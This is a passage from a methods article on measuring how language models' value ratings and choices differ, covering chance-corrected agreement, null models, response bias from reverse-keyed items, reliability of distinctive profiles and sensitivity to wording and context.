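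The results may not apply to values. A model can rate the word "loyalty" without giving anything up, whereas a value conflict might make it choose between loyalty and honesty. The study also included no frontier proprietary models, and the researchers turned off or limited step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it. Each scale had one main prompt, so a quirk in how a model reads that prompt would recur in all five runs and count as idiosyncrasy. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist in richer contexts or predict how models behave.

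### Setting up a study of values

A fully crossed design needs an answer from every model to every item. Refusals leave gaps, most likely on sensitive items, and the missing answers may be the ones that would have differed between models. Kriegmair and Wulff resubmitted failed prompts, sometimes with a reminder of the scale or a note about the scientific context, and lost less than 3% of the answers on any scale. The number of missing answers for each model and item is worth reporting.

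Each model should also answer each item several times, because a single run can't separate idiosyncrasy (d) from noise (e). *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own design. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade other systems, used three runs for this reason. Suppose the deviations have a variance of 0.5 in single runs and 0.3 when averaged over five runs. Averaging five runs removes four fifths of the noise variance, and this reduction is 0.2, so the noise variance in a single run is 0.25 and the remaining 0.25 is idiosyncrasy.

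Single answers can be noisy. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three items twice with identical prompts. Only 70.5% of the answers matched, and the two sets correlated at 0.55. But when the researchers averaged each model's answers over 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.92.

The runs need some randomness in how the model picks its words, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero, repeated answers are nearly always identical, so there appears to be no noise, but any quirk in that one answer remains. In Kriegmair and Wulff's data, the average of five runs at temperature 1 agreed with human ratings better than a single answer at temperature zero, for all ten models and all 14 scales. The correlation rose by 0.032 on average.

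Repeating the same wording of an item doesn't reduce the error that the wording introduces. Suppose a model's answers have a variance of 0.20 across wordings and 0.25 across runs of the same wording. With 20 runs of one wording, the error variance in the model's average is 0.20 + 0.25/20, or 0.21. Running five wordings four times each takes the same number of calls and reduces the error variance to 0.20/5 + 0.25/20, or 0.05. The wordings have to mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the task, the answer format and the scoring constant.

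These are the main effects to include for a questionnaire with several items per value:

| Effect | What its variance measures |
|---|---|
| Item | Consensus about which items matter more |
| Model | Differences in general rating level |
| Model's slope on the norm | How far models stretch or mute the typical pattern |
| Model × value | Idiosyncrasy about a whole value, such as security |
| Model × item | Idiosyncrasy about one item beyond its value |
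| Developer × value | Patterns that one developer's models share |
| Model × item × wording | Reactions to a particular phrasing |
| Residual | Noise between runs |

The model × value effect matters most for a claim about values. If nearly all the idiosyncrasy comes from the model × item effect, the models are reacting to individual sentences and may not differ on the values behind them.

Small studies often have too little data to estimate all these effects, and the software then fails to converge. *Who Did I Swipe On?*, which applied the Social Accuracy Model to dating profiles, had to drop the differences between judges for this reason. It also treated the average profile and the positive profile as one because they correlated at 0.94. Researchers should report which effects they dropped and whether the main results changed.

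The variances belong in the report alongside the percentages, because adding items that every model rejects would shift the percentages even if no model's values had changed. Temperature and scoring method need separate checks, because running more trials under one setting doesn't average out their effects. *Hidden Measurement Error* recommends repeating the analysis under other settings and reporting how much the results change.

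Every variance estimate also needs an interval. A study of ten models has only ten values from which to estimate the variance in general rating level. Even if each model's level were measured without noise, the 95% interval would run from about half the estimate to more than three times it. Adding models would narrow this interval far more than adding items.

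## Correcting for expected agreement when answers are choices

Many value tests ask a model to pick one of several options, such as which of four actions to recommend. The simplest way to compare two models is to calculate the percentage of questions on which they pick the same option. Popular options inflate this percentage, much as a normative profile inflates a correlation. To correct for this, a researcher needs a null model, which specifies how often two models would agree if they shared only certain listed factors.

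### Kappa

Suppose two models answer 100 questions that each have one popular and one unpopular option, and both models pick the popular option 90% of the time. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, both will pick the popular option on 81 questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both will pick the unpopular one on 1 question, so they will agree 82% of the time. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses any agreement beyond this level as a share of the most that is possible:

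kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

All the models in this table pick the popular option on 90 of the 100 questions.

| Pair | Both popular | Both unpopular | Different | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 18 | 82% | 0 |
| 2 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | −0.11 |

The models in pair 3 never pick an unpopular option together. They disagree as often as their 90% rates allow, but their kappa is only slightly negative. If both models split their choices evenly between popular and unpopular options, kappa could fall to −1, and 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80 instead of 0.44.

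Kappa needs categories that mean the same thing on every question, such as "popular" and "unpopular". The letters A and B usually don't meet this requirement. Suppose the popular option is A on half of the questions and B on the other half. If a researcher calculates kappa from the letters, the expected agreement drops to 50% because each model picks A half of the time. The kappa for pair 1 then rises from 0 to 0.64, although no model has changed an answer.

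### Measures that need right answers

On tests of knowledge, the right answer can serve as the fixed category. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used it to study whether AI models make the same mistakes. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), has the same form as kappa but uses the probability that a model assigns to each option. For the observed agreement, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products, and average the totals over all questions. The expected agreement is

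p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (K − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and K is the number of options. The second term assumes that unrelated models spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options.

In one of the paper's examples, two models answer two questions with two options each. The first model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on question one and 0.8 on question two, and the second model gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is right on question one and wrong on question two. The observed agreement is 0.61. Each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is about 0.51 and CAPA is 0.21. An older measure, which counts only whether both models are right or both are wrong, would give a score of 1, meaning perfect agreement.

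Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler method and looked only at questions that both models got wrong. The answers came from two public collections, one from Stanford's HELM project, which evaluates models, and one from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if random | Same wrong answer, observed |
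|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Both studies also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

Neither measure can be applied to values unchanged, because both require a right answer. CAPA uses it to calculate p₁ and p₂, and Kim and colleagues use it to decide which questions to keep. A question such as whether to report a friend's minor tax fraud has no agreed right answer. Goel and colleagues suggest an adjustment for preference judgments, but it only stretches the negative end of the scale so that complete opposition scores −1, and the calculation still requires p₁ and p₂.

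A researcher could partly fix the problem by replacing the right answer with the most popular one and measuring how often two models agree when both reject it. But the remaining options are rarely equally attractive. If the four options attract 70%, 25%, 4% and 1% of models, two unrelated models that both reject the favourite will agree 71% of the time, because most such models choose the second option. They would agree only 33% of the time if choices were spread evenly across the remaining three options. Knowledge tests have the same problem when one wrong answer is especially tempting, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

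### Adding question difficulty

Questions also differ in difficulty, which creates agreement that accuracy alone doesn't predict. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and two unrelated models each get 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right. Both have an accuracy of 60%, so a null model based on accuracy predicts that they will be right together or wrong together on 52% of questions. But they will match on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, an average of 70%. The resulting kappa of 0.38 comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between questions.

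Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters in real data. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. In its one-dimensional form, the probability that model j gets item i right is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how strongly success on it depends on ability. As in the Thurstonian model described earlier, Φ converts the result into a probability. The researchers fitted this equation to all the models at once and subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then subtracted each model's average residual and correlated the residuals of every pair of models. This closely resembles calculating distinctive similarity, with the predicted probabilities in place of the norm.

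They used the same two data sources as Kim and colleagues. The HELM set had 72 models and 14,042 questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and the Hugging Face set had 451 models and 11,994 harder questions. To record which mistakes the models made, they treated every option as a separate item. A model gets an item right if it chooses the correct option or doesn't choose a wrong one. This turned the HELM questions into 56,168 items.

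They compared four null models: the two from the earlier studies, a version of their own equation in which all items are equally easy, and the full equation. Agreement between AI models was well above what the first three predicted. It exceeded the full equation's prediction by far less, and for some pairs of AI models the correlation fell from strongly positive to slightly negative. The result was similar when they treated each question as one item.

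### When similar models hide their similarity

This result doesn't prove that the models are independent, because each question's difficulty is estimated from the same models' answers. If every model in a study has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will just look hard. That is why the excess agreement among OpenAI's models disappeared when Jo and colleagues used only those models.

They showed the same effect with models whose similarity they could control. They trained 57 small models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were logistic regressions and small neural networks. When they analysed only the random forests, the forests seemed unrelated, and the fitted equation rated many cases as extremely easy or extremely hard. As they added the other kinds of model, and finally 25 artificial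 models whose answers were right or wrong at random, the difficulty estimates became less extreme and the similarity of the random forests appeared.

The HELM result therefore has two possible explanations. Difficulty may account for the agreement, or the 72 models may be too alike for the analysis to detect what they share. Jo and colleagues could not tell which is correct. For the Hugging Face set, they gave the models two dimensions of ability instead of one, and the models formed two clusters. These tended to match developers and model families, and did not match strengths in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that these models share something beyond difficulty, and that a null model with a second dimension would wrongly count it as expected agreement.

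### A null model that explains everything

Jo and colleagues also proved that a rich enough null model can explain away any agreement. Such a null model could give each question a hidden list of probabilities, one for each AI model, set to 1 if that model got the question right and 0 if it got it wrong. Given this list, nothing is left to chance, so the models' answers are statistically independent. The list also reproduces the data perfectly, so even two copies of the same model would show no excess agreement.

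Nobody would choose that null model, but the researchers proved that the remaining correlations between AI models shrink to zero as null models grow richer and fit the data more closely. In both data sets, the correlations moved towards zero as the researchers raised the number of ability dimensions from 1 to 64.

Data alone therefore can't determine how much agreement counts as excess. In a study of values, a hidden dimension for "behaves like a helpful assistant" might fit the answers very well. Including it would remove any similarity that comes from assistant training. This helps a researcher find what else the models share, but it hides the relevant evidence if the question is whether that training makes them alike.

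Their guidelines start with choices that the researcher should justify. The AI models should be diverse in developer and design, and the questions should cover the full range of skills the test is meant to measure. The researcher should choose null models based on theory about how AI models behave, not on which null model fits best. For each factor that can produce agreement, such as ability, question difficulty or shared training, the researcher has to decide whether to treat that agreement as expected or as part of the subject of the study.

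The next step is to run the analysis under every reasonable null model. If the results agree, the conclusion is sound. If they don't, the researcher should look for the reason, as Jo and colleagues did when they checked whether their clusters matched subjects or developers.

This table adapts the idea to value questions.

| Null model | What it treats as expected | What excess agreement then means |
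|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Luck only | Any shared tendency, including a liking for popular options |
| Item popularity | How popular each option is on each item | Shared departures from the popular choices |
| Item popularity, plus each model's pull towards it | Also how strongly each model favours popular options | Shared departures on particular items |
| Item popularity within each developer | Also each developer's usual choices | Similarity beyond having the same developer |

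### Item popularity for value questions

On value questions, the correction uses each option's popularity instead of the item's difficulty. Popularity is the share of a reference group that picks the option. If unrelated models choose options at those rates, their expected agreement on an item is the sum of the squared shares. For an item with four options, shares of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% give an expected agreement of 0.54. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.94, and shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.30.

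Subtracting these figures from the raw agreement gives a sensible zero point, but it doesn't change which pairs look most alike, because all pairs answer the same items and the researcher subtracts the same total from each. To find pairs that share unusual choices, the researcher needs residuals, as in the work by Jo and colleagues. With two options, the researcher scores the popular choice as 1 and the other as 0, subtracts the popular choice's popularity from each score, and multiplies the two models' residuals. In this invented example, both pairs agree on three items out of four.

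| Item | Share picking the popular option | Pair 1 | Product | Pair 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Both popular | +0.01 | Both unpopular | +0.81 |
| 2 | 90% | Both popular | +0.01 | Both popular | +0.01 |
| 3 | 60% | Both popular | +0.16 | Both popular | +0.16 |
| 4 | 60% | Different | −0.24 | Different | −0.24 |
| Total | | | −0.06 | | +0.74 |

For unrelated models, the products average zero on every item. Pair 1 scores about zero because it agrees only on popular choices. Nearly all of pair 2's score comes from one shared unpopular choice. That match could be due to chance, so a real study needs many items. On items with more options, each option can have its own residual.

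The correction for item popularity also needs the equivalent of a slope, because some models pick the popular option more consistently than others. Two such models will agree often without sharing any particular value. One way to allow for this is to raise each option's popularity to a power k, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A model with k = 1 follows the reference group's rates, one with k = 0 picks at random, and a model with a higher k picks the most popular option more often. With k = 2, shares of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% become about 92%, 7% and less than 1% each. Two unrelated models would then agree on that item 84% of the time, compared with 54% if both had k = 1. The researcher can estimate k for each model from all its answers and use the adjusted probabilities to calculate the residuals.

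### Estimating popularity from the other models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, show how to estimate popularity from the models themselves. They gave 38 models questions from ten tests and asked each question five times. For every pair of models, they looked at the answers where at least one model was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match, so a tempting wrong option raises the expected agreement. Finally, they multiplied the average of these estimates by the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is:

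p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' overall error rates. If both are 0.4, this chance is 0.25. If wrong answers match 70% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.25 × 0.7 ≈ 0.18. Under a null model that spreads wrong answers evenly over three options, it would be only 0.08.

This baseline allows for tempting options but not for differences in difficulty. The two unrelated models in the example with easy and hard questions also have error rates of 0.4, but their errors cluster on the hard questions, so the chance that both are wrong when at least one is rises from 0.25 to 0.45. If their answers match 70% of the time when both are wrong, their chance-corrected agreement would be 0.17 even though they have nothing else in common. In the real data, the average corrected agreement was 0.17 for the fifth of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for the fifth with the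 least similar, so differences in difficulty could account for much of the agreement.

Difficulty is less likely to explain the gap between those two groups, which was the study's main finding. Tieman and Markou measured how similarly the models wrote by compressing their answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. Models that wrote less alike shared fewer mistakes on all ten tests, after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. So a null model that underestimates average agreement can still be useful for comparing pairs.

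Value researchers can borrow several techniques from Tieman and Markou. Squaring the observed shares overstates expected agreement when the reference group is small, because it counts every model as matching itself. If ten models pick at random among four options, the squared shares add up to 0.325 on average instead of 0.25. Tieman and Markou avoid this by never comparing an answer with itself. They also compare all five of one model's answers with all five of the other's, which gives 25 comparisons per question and keeps information that would be lost if they used only each model's most common answer. To calculate margins of error, they resample whole models instead of pairs, because their 703 pairs come from only 38 models.

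If each model answers once, counting matches this way sets a pair's expected agreement to the average agreement among all pairs of the other models. Excess agreement therefore averages exactly zero over all pairs, however alike the models are. As with ratings, a claim about the whole group needs an outside reference, such as people's answers to the same items.

### A task with no right answer

A null model can also be based on features of the options instead of anyone's choices. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares the sentences that models and people pick out of web pages. The human data were 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 documents, taken from a website where people highlight passages for their own purposes. Eighteen models ranked all the sentences in each document by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth of each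 ranking, or 14 sentences in a typical document of 70.

People and models both tend to pick sentences of certain lengths from certain parts of a document. To measure how much overlap this creates, the researchers repeatedly replaced each chosen sentence with a random one of similar position and length. They then subtracted the average overlap between these random sets from the real overlap.

| Comparison | Observed overlap | Expected overlap | Excess |
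|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 62.3% | 42.0% | 20.3 points |
| Two readers | 29.2% | 25.2% | 4.0 points |

Position and length account for two thirds of the overlap between the two models. These models were also unusually similar. The median excess over all 153 pairs of models was 9.3 points, and 28 pairs scored below the figure for readers. Two separate answers from GPT-5.4 had an excess of 27.2 points, so even a model compared with itself scores far below 100.

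Because this null model doesn't depend on which sentences are popular among the AI models, it can detect agreement across the whole group. The drawback is that agreement on a sentence everyone finds important also counts as excess. A baseline based on each sentence's popularity among the same models would remove that agreement and bring the average excess to about zero.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe also checked their null model against selections that should have nothing in common. All six comparisons that involved random selections came within 0.6 points of zero. An earlier version failed this check because it sometimes replaced two sentences with the same one, which shrank the random sets and made the expected overlap too low. A study of values can include a similar check, using artificial respondents that choose options at random according to their popularity. If these respondents agree more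 than expected, the calculation contains an error.

Models still agreed with each other more than readers did when the researchers varied how closely a replacement had to match the original sentence, but the size of the gap changed a lot. The gap also depended on how they selected the sentences. They had used each model's top choices but a random sample of each reader's highlights, since readers don't rank them. With this method, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed with each other 16.3 points more than readers did. Sampling the models' choices at random too halved that gap to 8.2 points.

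The models also had instructions while the readers did not, and this difference was harder to remove. When the researchers asked a model to predict what readers would highlight instead of ranking sentences by importance, its agreement with its original selection fell to 39% of its usual agreement with itself. When they reworded the instruction without changing its purpose, the figure was 91%. Some of the agreement between models may therefore come from having the same task. One of the researchers runs the highlighting website.

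Comparisons of models and people on value questions can go wrong in the same way. If researchers ask models to choose the most ethical option but ask people what they would do, part of the difference in answers will come from the difference in questions.

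## Telling value differences from response habits and noise

Removing the normative profile leaves everything that sets a respondent's answers apart from the average, and only some of those differences may reflect values. The rest may be noise or response bias, a tendency to favour high ratings or the option listed first, regardless of the item's content. Averaging many runs reduces noise but not bias, which recurs in every run.

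### Reverse-keyed items

Agreeing with "Old customs should guide how people live" raises a respondent's score for tradition, and agreeing with "People should feel free to drop old customs" lowers it. Psychologists call the first item forward-keyed and the second reverse-keyed. Someone who cares about tradition will agree with the first and disagree with the second, but someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

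Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use this difference to separate a trait from a bias. Their equation for a single answer is

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level on the trait and b is the bias. The sign k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reversed ones. A respondent's average answer is therefore F = θ + b on the forward items and R = 2m − θ + b on the reversed ones. Half the difference between the two averages gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

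θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

The models in this table are invented. They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, so m is 3.

| Model | Forward average | Reversed average | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| B | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | +0.8 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 | −0.4 |

A and B look identical on the forward items alone, and C looks different. Using both kinds of item shows that B and C have the same trait level but opposite biases.

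The method also works for choices. Suppose a model picks honesty over loyalty 80% of the time when honesty is listed first and 50% of the time when it is listed second. Its preference for honesty is the average of the two, 65%, and listing an option first adds 15 points.

Reversed items help only if the researcher scores them correctly. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had AI models answer a workplace survey in the role of real employees. Of its 68 items, 13 were reverse-keyed. The ranking of the models changed when they corrected an earlier analysis by reversing the models' answers to these items before comparing them with people's.

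### How much of the variation between models is bias

Meyer and colleagues also showed how to tell whether bias or the trait accounts for more of the variation in a group. Differences in the trait move respondents' averages on forward and reversed items in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. The two averages therefore correlate negatively across respondents who differ mainly in the trait and positively across those who differ mainly in bias. With enough items to make noise negligible, a correlation of ρ means bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the variation.

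One study compared 56 models' answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire with existing answers from 20,993 people. For each trait, 40% to 60% of the items were reversed. For neuroticism, the correlation between raw scores on the regular and reversed items was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so response bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models.

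Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without them, the correlations for models still ranged from +0.55 to +0.74, which puts the share of bias at 78% to 87%. A model that misread reversed items as forward items would also look biased. Models often have trouble with negation, but dropping reversed items that contained a negation barely changed the correlations.

The models leaned sometimes towards "Yes" and sometimes towards "No", which counts against the idea that training them to be agreeable makes them say yes to everything. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes earlier research with 37,975 question variations in which models leaned towards "No" in English, the opposite of the usual human tendency.

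More capable models had less bias, but the link with size was weak. Among the 46 open-weight models (1 to 70 billion parameters), the correlation between size and the strength of the bias was between −0.14 and −0.25 and never statistically significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias was the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

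Bias can also make a questionnaire look dependable. Researchers often judge a scale by how strongly its items correlate with each other, usually using Cronbach's alpha. If every item is forward-keyed, a habit of giving high ratings raises all the scores together. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking. Among models, alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on measures with few or no reversed items, which would normally count as good evidence of a trait. On balanced measures, the average correlation between items was close to zero. Among people, consistency fell much less as the share of reversed items rose.

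The 81–90% figure is a share of the variation between models, so even a small bias could account for most of it if the models had nearly the same trait level. Most of the models were fairly small, and the study covered personality and risk, not values. A group of frontier models might give a lower figure, although the forward and reversed averages of the ten proprietary models also correlated positively.

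### Which biases survive in a value profile

On the PVQ-40, agreeing with an item always raises the score for its value. A constant tendency to agree raises all ten value scores equally, changing only the profile's elevation, which the usual scoring removes. The bias that Meyer and colleagues measured therefore matters less for the shape of a PVQ-40 profile than for a comparison of two models on a single uncentred scale.

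It does change the shape of a profile when some values have more reversed items than others. If p is the proportion of reversed items for a value, the score after reverse-scoring is

score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

Suppose a model has a trait level of 3 on each of three values and a bias of +0.5. It scores 3.5 on the value measured with only forward items, 3.0 on the one measured with a balanced set, and 2.5 on the one measured with only reversed items. Subtracting its average score of 3 leaves +0.5, 0 and −0.5, which looks like a set of priorities. A second model with the same bias would have a distinctive similarity of +1 with the first, and a model with the opposite bias would have −1, even if all three models had the same values.

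Combining several questionnaires creates a similar problem. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most consistent within one questionnaire and less so across several, so subtracting one overall average from a combined profile leaves part of each questionnaire's bias behind. Centring also doesn't correct for ceiling effects or for a habit of using the ends of the scale, which stretches the profile. For example, if a bias pushes every rating up by one point but benevolence already has the top rating, benevolence will look less important relative to the model's other values.

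### Why distinctive profiles are less reliable

*Reliability* (Revelle and Condon, 2014) defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. A true score is the average a respondent would get over endless repetitions, so it includes any bias present in every repetition. Reliability also equals the expected correlation between two measurements of the same thing, provided their errors are independent and equally large.

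For a profile, the relevant variance is across the values. As before, S, D and E are the variances of the norm, the distinctive deviations and the noise. If the three parts are unrelated, then

reliability of the raw profile = (S + D) / (S + D + E)

reliability of the distinctive profile = D / (D + E)

Subtracting the norm removes S, which is the largest and most repeatable part, and leaves all the noise.

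| Norm (S) | Distinctive (D) | Noise (E) | Raw reliability | Distinctive reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2% | 8% | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the second row, a model's raw profile correlates at 0.95 with itself when the researcher repeats the questionnaire, but its distinctive profile correlates at only 0.50. The distinctive profiles of two models with identical distinctive values would also correlate at 0.50 on average. A researcher who expected a correlation of 1 would wrongly conclude that the models differed.

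People show a similar but smaller drop. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* compared what people wanted in a partner with what they had wanted 13 years earlier. The average correlation was 0.73 for raw profiles and 0.53 for distinctive ones. Some preferences presumably did change over 13 years, so these figures reflect both real change and noise.

A test can rank models reliably overall and still give unreliable profiles of individual models. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well the confidence of 33 models separated their right answers from their wrong ones in six subject areas. When the test was split into random halves, the models' overall scores correlated at 0.87 between halves, but the median correlation between the two halves of a model's six-area profile was 0.16. Although this study didn't measure values, a value study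 could have the same problem and report only the correlation for overall scores.

The problem affects any difference between two correlated scores. If two scores have equal variances, an average reliability of r̄ and a correlation of c, their difference has a reliability of (r̄ − c) / (1 − c). With r̄ = 0.9 and c = 0.8, the reliability is 0.5. Crawford, Sutherland and Garthwaite (2008), in *On the reliability and standard errors of measurement of contrast measures*, applied a formula for difference scores to a set of tests that neuropsychologists use and found that most differences between scores had low reliability.

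Averaging more runs can raise distinctive reliability. If a single run has a distinctive reliability of 0.50, averaging four runs cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the reliability to 0.80, and averaging nine raises it to 0.90. In general, averaging n runs changes a reliability of r to nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). Researchers can give a model each item in a fresh conversation as many times as their budget allows, whereas people would remember the questionnaire or get bored.

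### Correcting a correlation for noise

Independent noise does not change the expected covariance between two profiles, but it increases both of their variances. The correlation therefore shrinks by a known factor, and the psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to undo this:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two distinctive profiles both have a reliability of 0.50 and correlate at 0.40, the corrected similarity is 0.80. Revelle and Condon give an example from Spearman's work, in which ratings of the mental characteristics of pairs of brothers correlated at 0.52 before the correction and 0.81 after.

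The correction also magnifies sampling error, which is large when a profile has only a few values. An observed correlation of 0.40 across ten values has a 95% interval from about −0.31 to 0.82. Dividing by 0.50 widens the interval to −0.61 to 1.64, although no correlation can exceed 1. With 40 items, the corrected interval is still 0.20 to 1.27. These intervals treat the reliabilities as known exactly, but in practice the reliabilities are estimated from the same few values. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated realistic experiments on self-control in which the true correlation was 0.80, and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

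Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two profiles are uncorrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains that the formula is valid only under this assumption, and that measurement error can inflate a correlation as well as shrink it. Two AI models often have correlated errors. They may both favour the first option, react to the same odd phrase, or have the same imprecise norm subtracted from their scores. If such errors produce a correlation of 0.3 and both reliabilities are 0.50, the correction raises it to 0.6.

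It is often safer to use the formula in reverse, to calculate how high the observed correlation could be given the noise. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) did this in a study of whether irrelevant text makes different models fail on the same questions. On one test, noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 to no less than 0.22. The observed correlations were near zero, so noise could not have hidden a correlation of that size. Suppose a study of values finds a distinctive similarity of 0.45 between two models. If noise limits the observed similarity to 0.50, the models may have nearly the same distinctive values, but if the limit is 0.90, they share only part of their distinctive patterns.

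Studies that relate similarity to an outcome also need a measure of how reliably they rank pairs by similarity. *Personality similarity predicts synchronous neural responses in fMRI and EEG data* split a short personality survey in half and calculated the similarity of every pair of participants from each half. The two sets of similarities correlated at only 0.27. The researchers reported their results without correcting for this low reliability, which they considered the more conservative choice.

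### Sensitivity to wording

Reliability depends on what the researcher varies between measurements. Revelle and Condon distinguish reliability over time, over items, over alternative forms of a test and over raters. For an AI model, researchers can repeat the same prompt, reword it, translate it, place it in a different task or change how the model is asked to answer. High reliability over one of these does not guarantee high reliability over another.

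*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that scores from separate runs of its questionnaire correlated at 0.965 or higher. However, as the title indicates, the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) compared the effects of wording and random variation with the differences between models. They asked twelve models ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as trust, religion and abortion. They used 30 versions of the instructions, in neutral, friendly and combative tones, and repeated one version ten times. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across versions to the standard deviation across repeats, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers.

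This ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 usable combinations (42%). It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a well-known map of the world's cultures, a shift comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.1.

A ratio above 1 means that one answer to one version can't reliably place the model, but averages over many versions can still be useful. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 1.0 across versions and the versions are independent, the average of 30 has a standard error of 0.18. The versions in this study were similar, so averaging would help less. Most of the models were small, and even the larger ones are now old.

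The relative importance of wording also depends on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas, but only 4% in the number of ideas. Repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for 11% and 34%, respectively.

### Stability across deployment contexts

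In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences change with the task it is doing. They asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The models reasoned briefly before each choice and made over 1.2 million choices in all.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and the model's choices differed significantly in 37% of these comparisons. They then tested Llama-3.3-70B in more detail to compare the effect of context with that of smaller changes. Changing the context significantly changed its choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording did so in 10% and changing the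 temperature in 5%.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including saving lives, receiving money, and an AI avoiding shutdown. The researchers used a Thurstonian model to fit utilities separately for each context. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

These two results are compatible for the same reason two models can have very similar raw profiles and opposite distinctive ones. Nearly every ranking puts saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above debt, which keeps the overall correlation high. The order within a single category was less stable. For outcomes about human life, each model's lowest correlation between two contexts averaged 0.71 across the five models, and Qwen3-30B's was 0.42.

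The trade-offs between outcomes also changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio of their utilities across five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, though random variation alone would put this figure above 1. Ratios are also unstable when a utility is close to zero, which probably explains some of the most extreme changes, such as a 155-fold one for Mistral Small 4. The rank changes are better evidence because the researchers tested them against sampling error.

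This doesn't settle whether differences between models persist. A context that moves every model in the same direction can change their profiles without changing the differences between them. For example, all five models ranked countries in the Global South higher, relative to their own average, when writing a video script, and lower when they had no task. A researcher could remove such shared shifts by subtracting a separate norm for each context, then check whether each model's distinctive profile recurs.

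### Stability across languages

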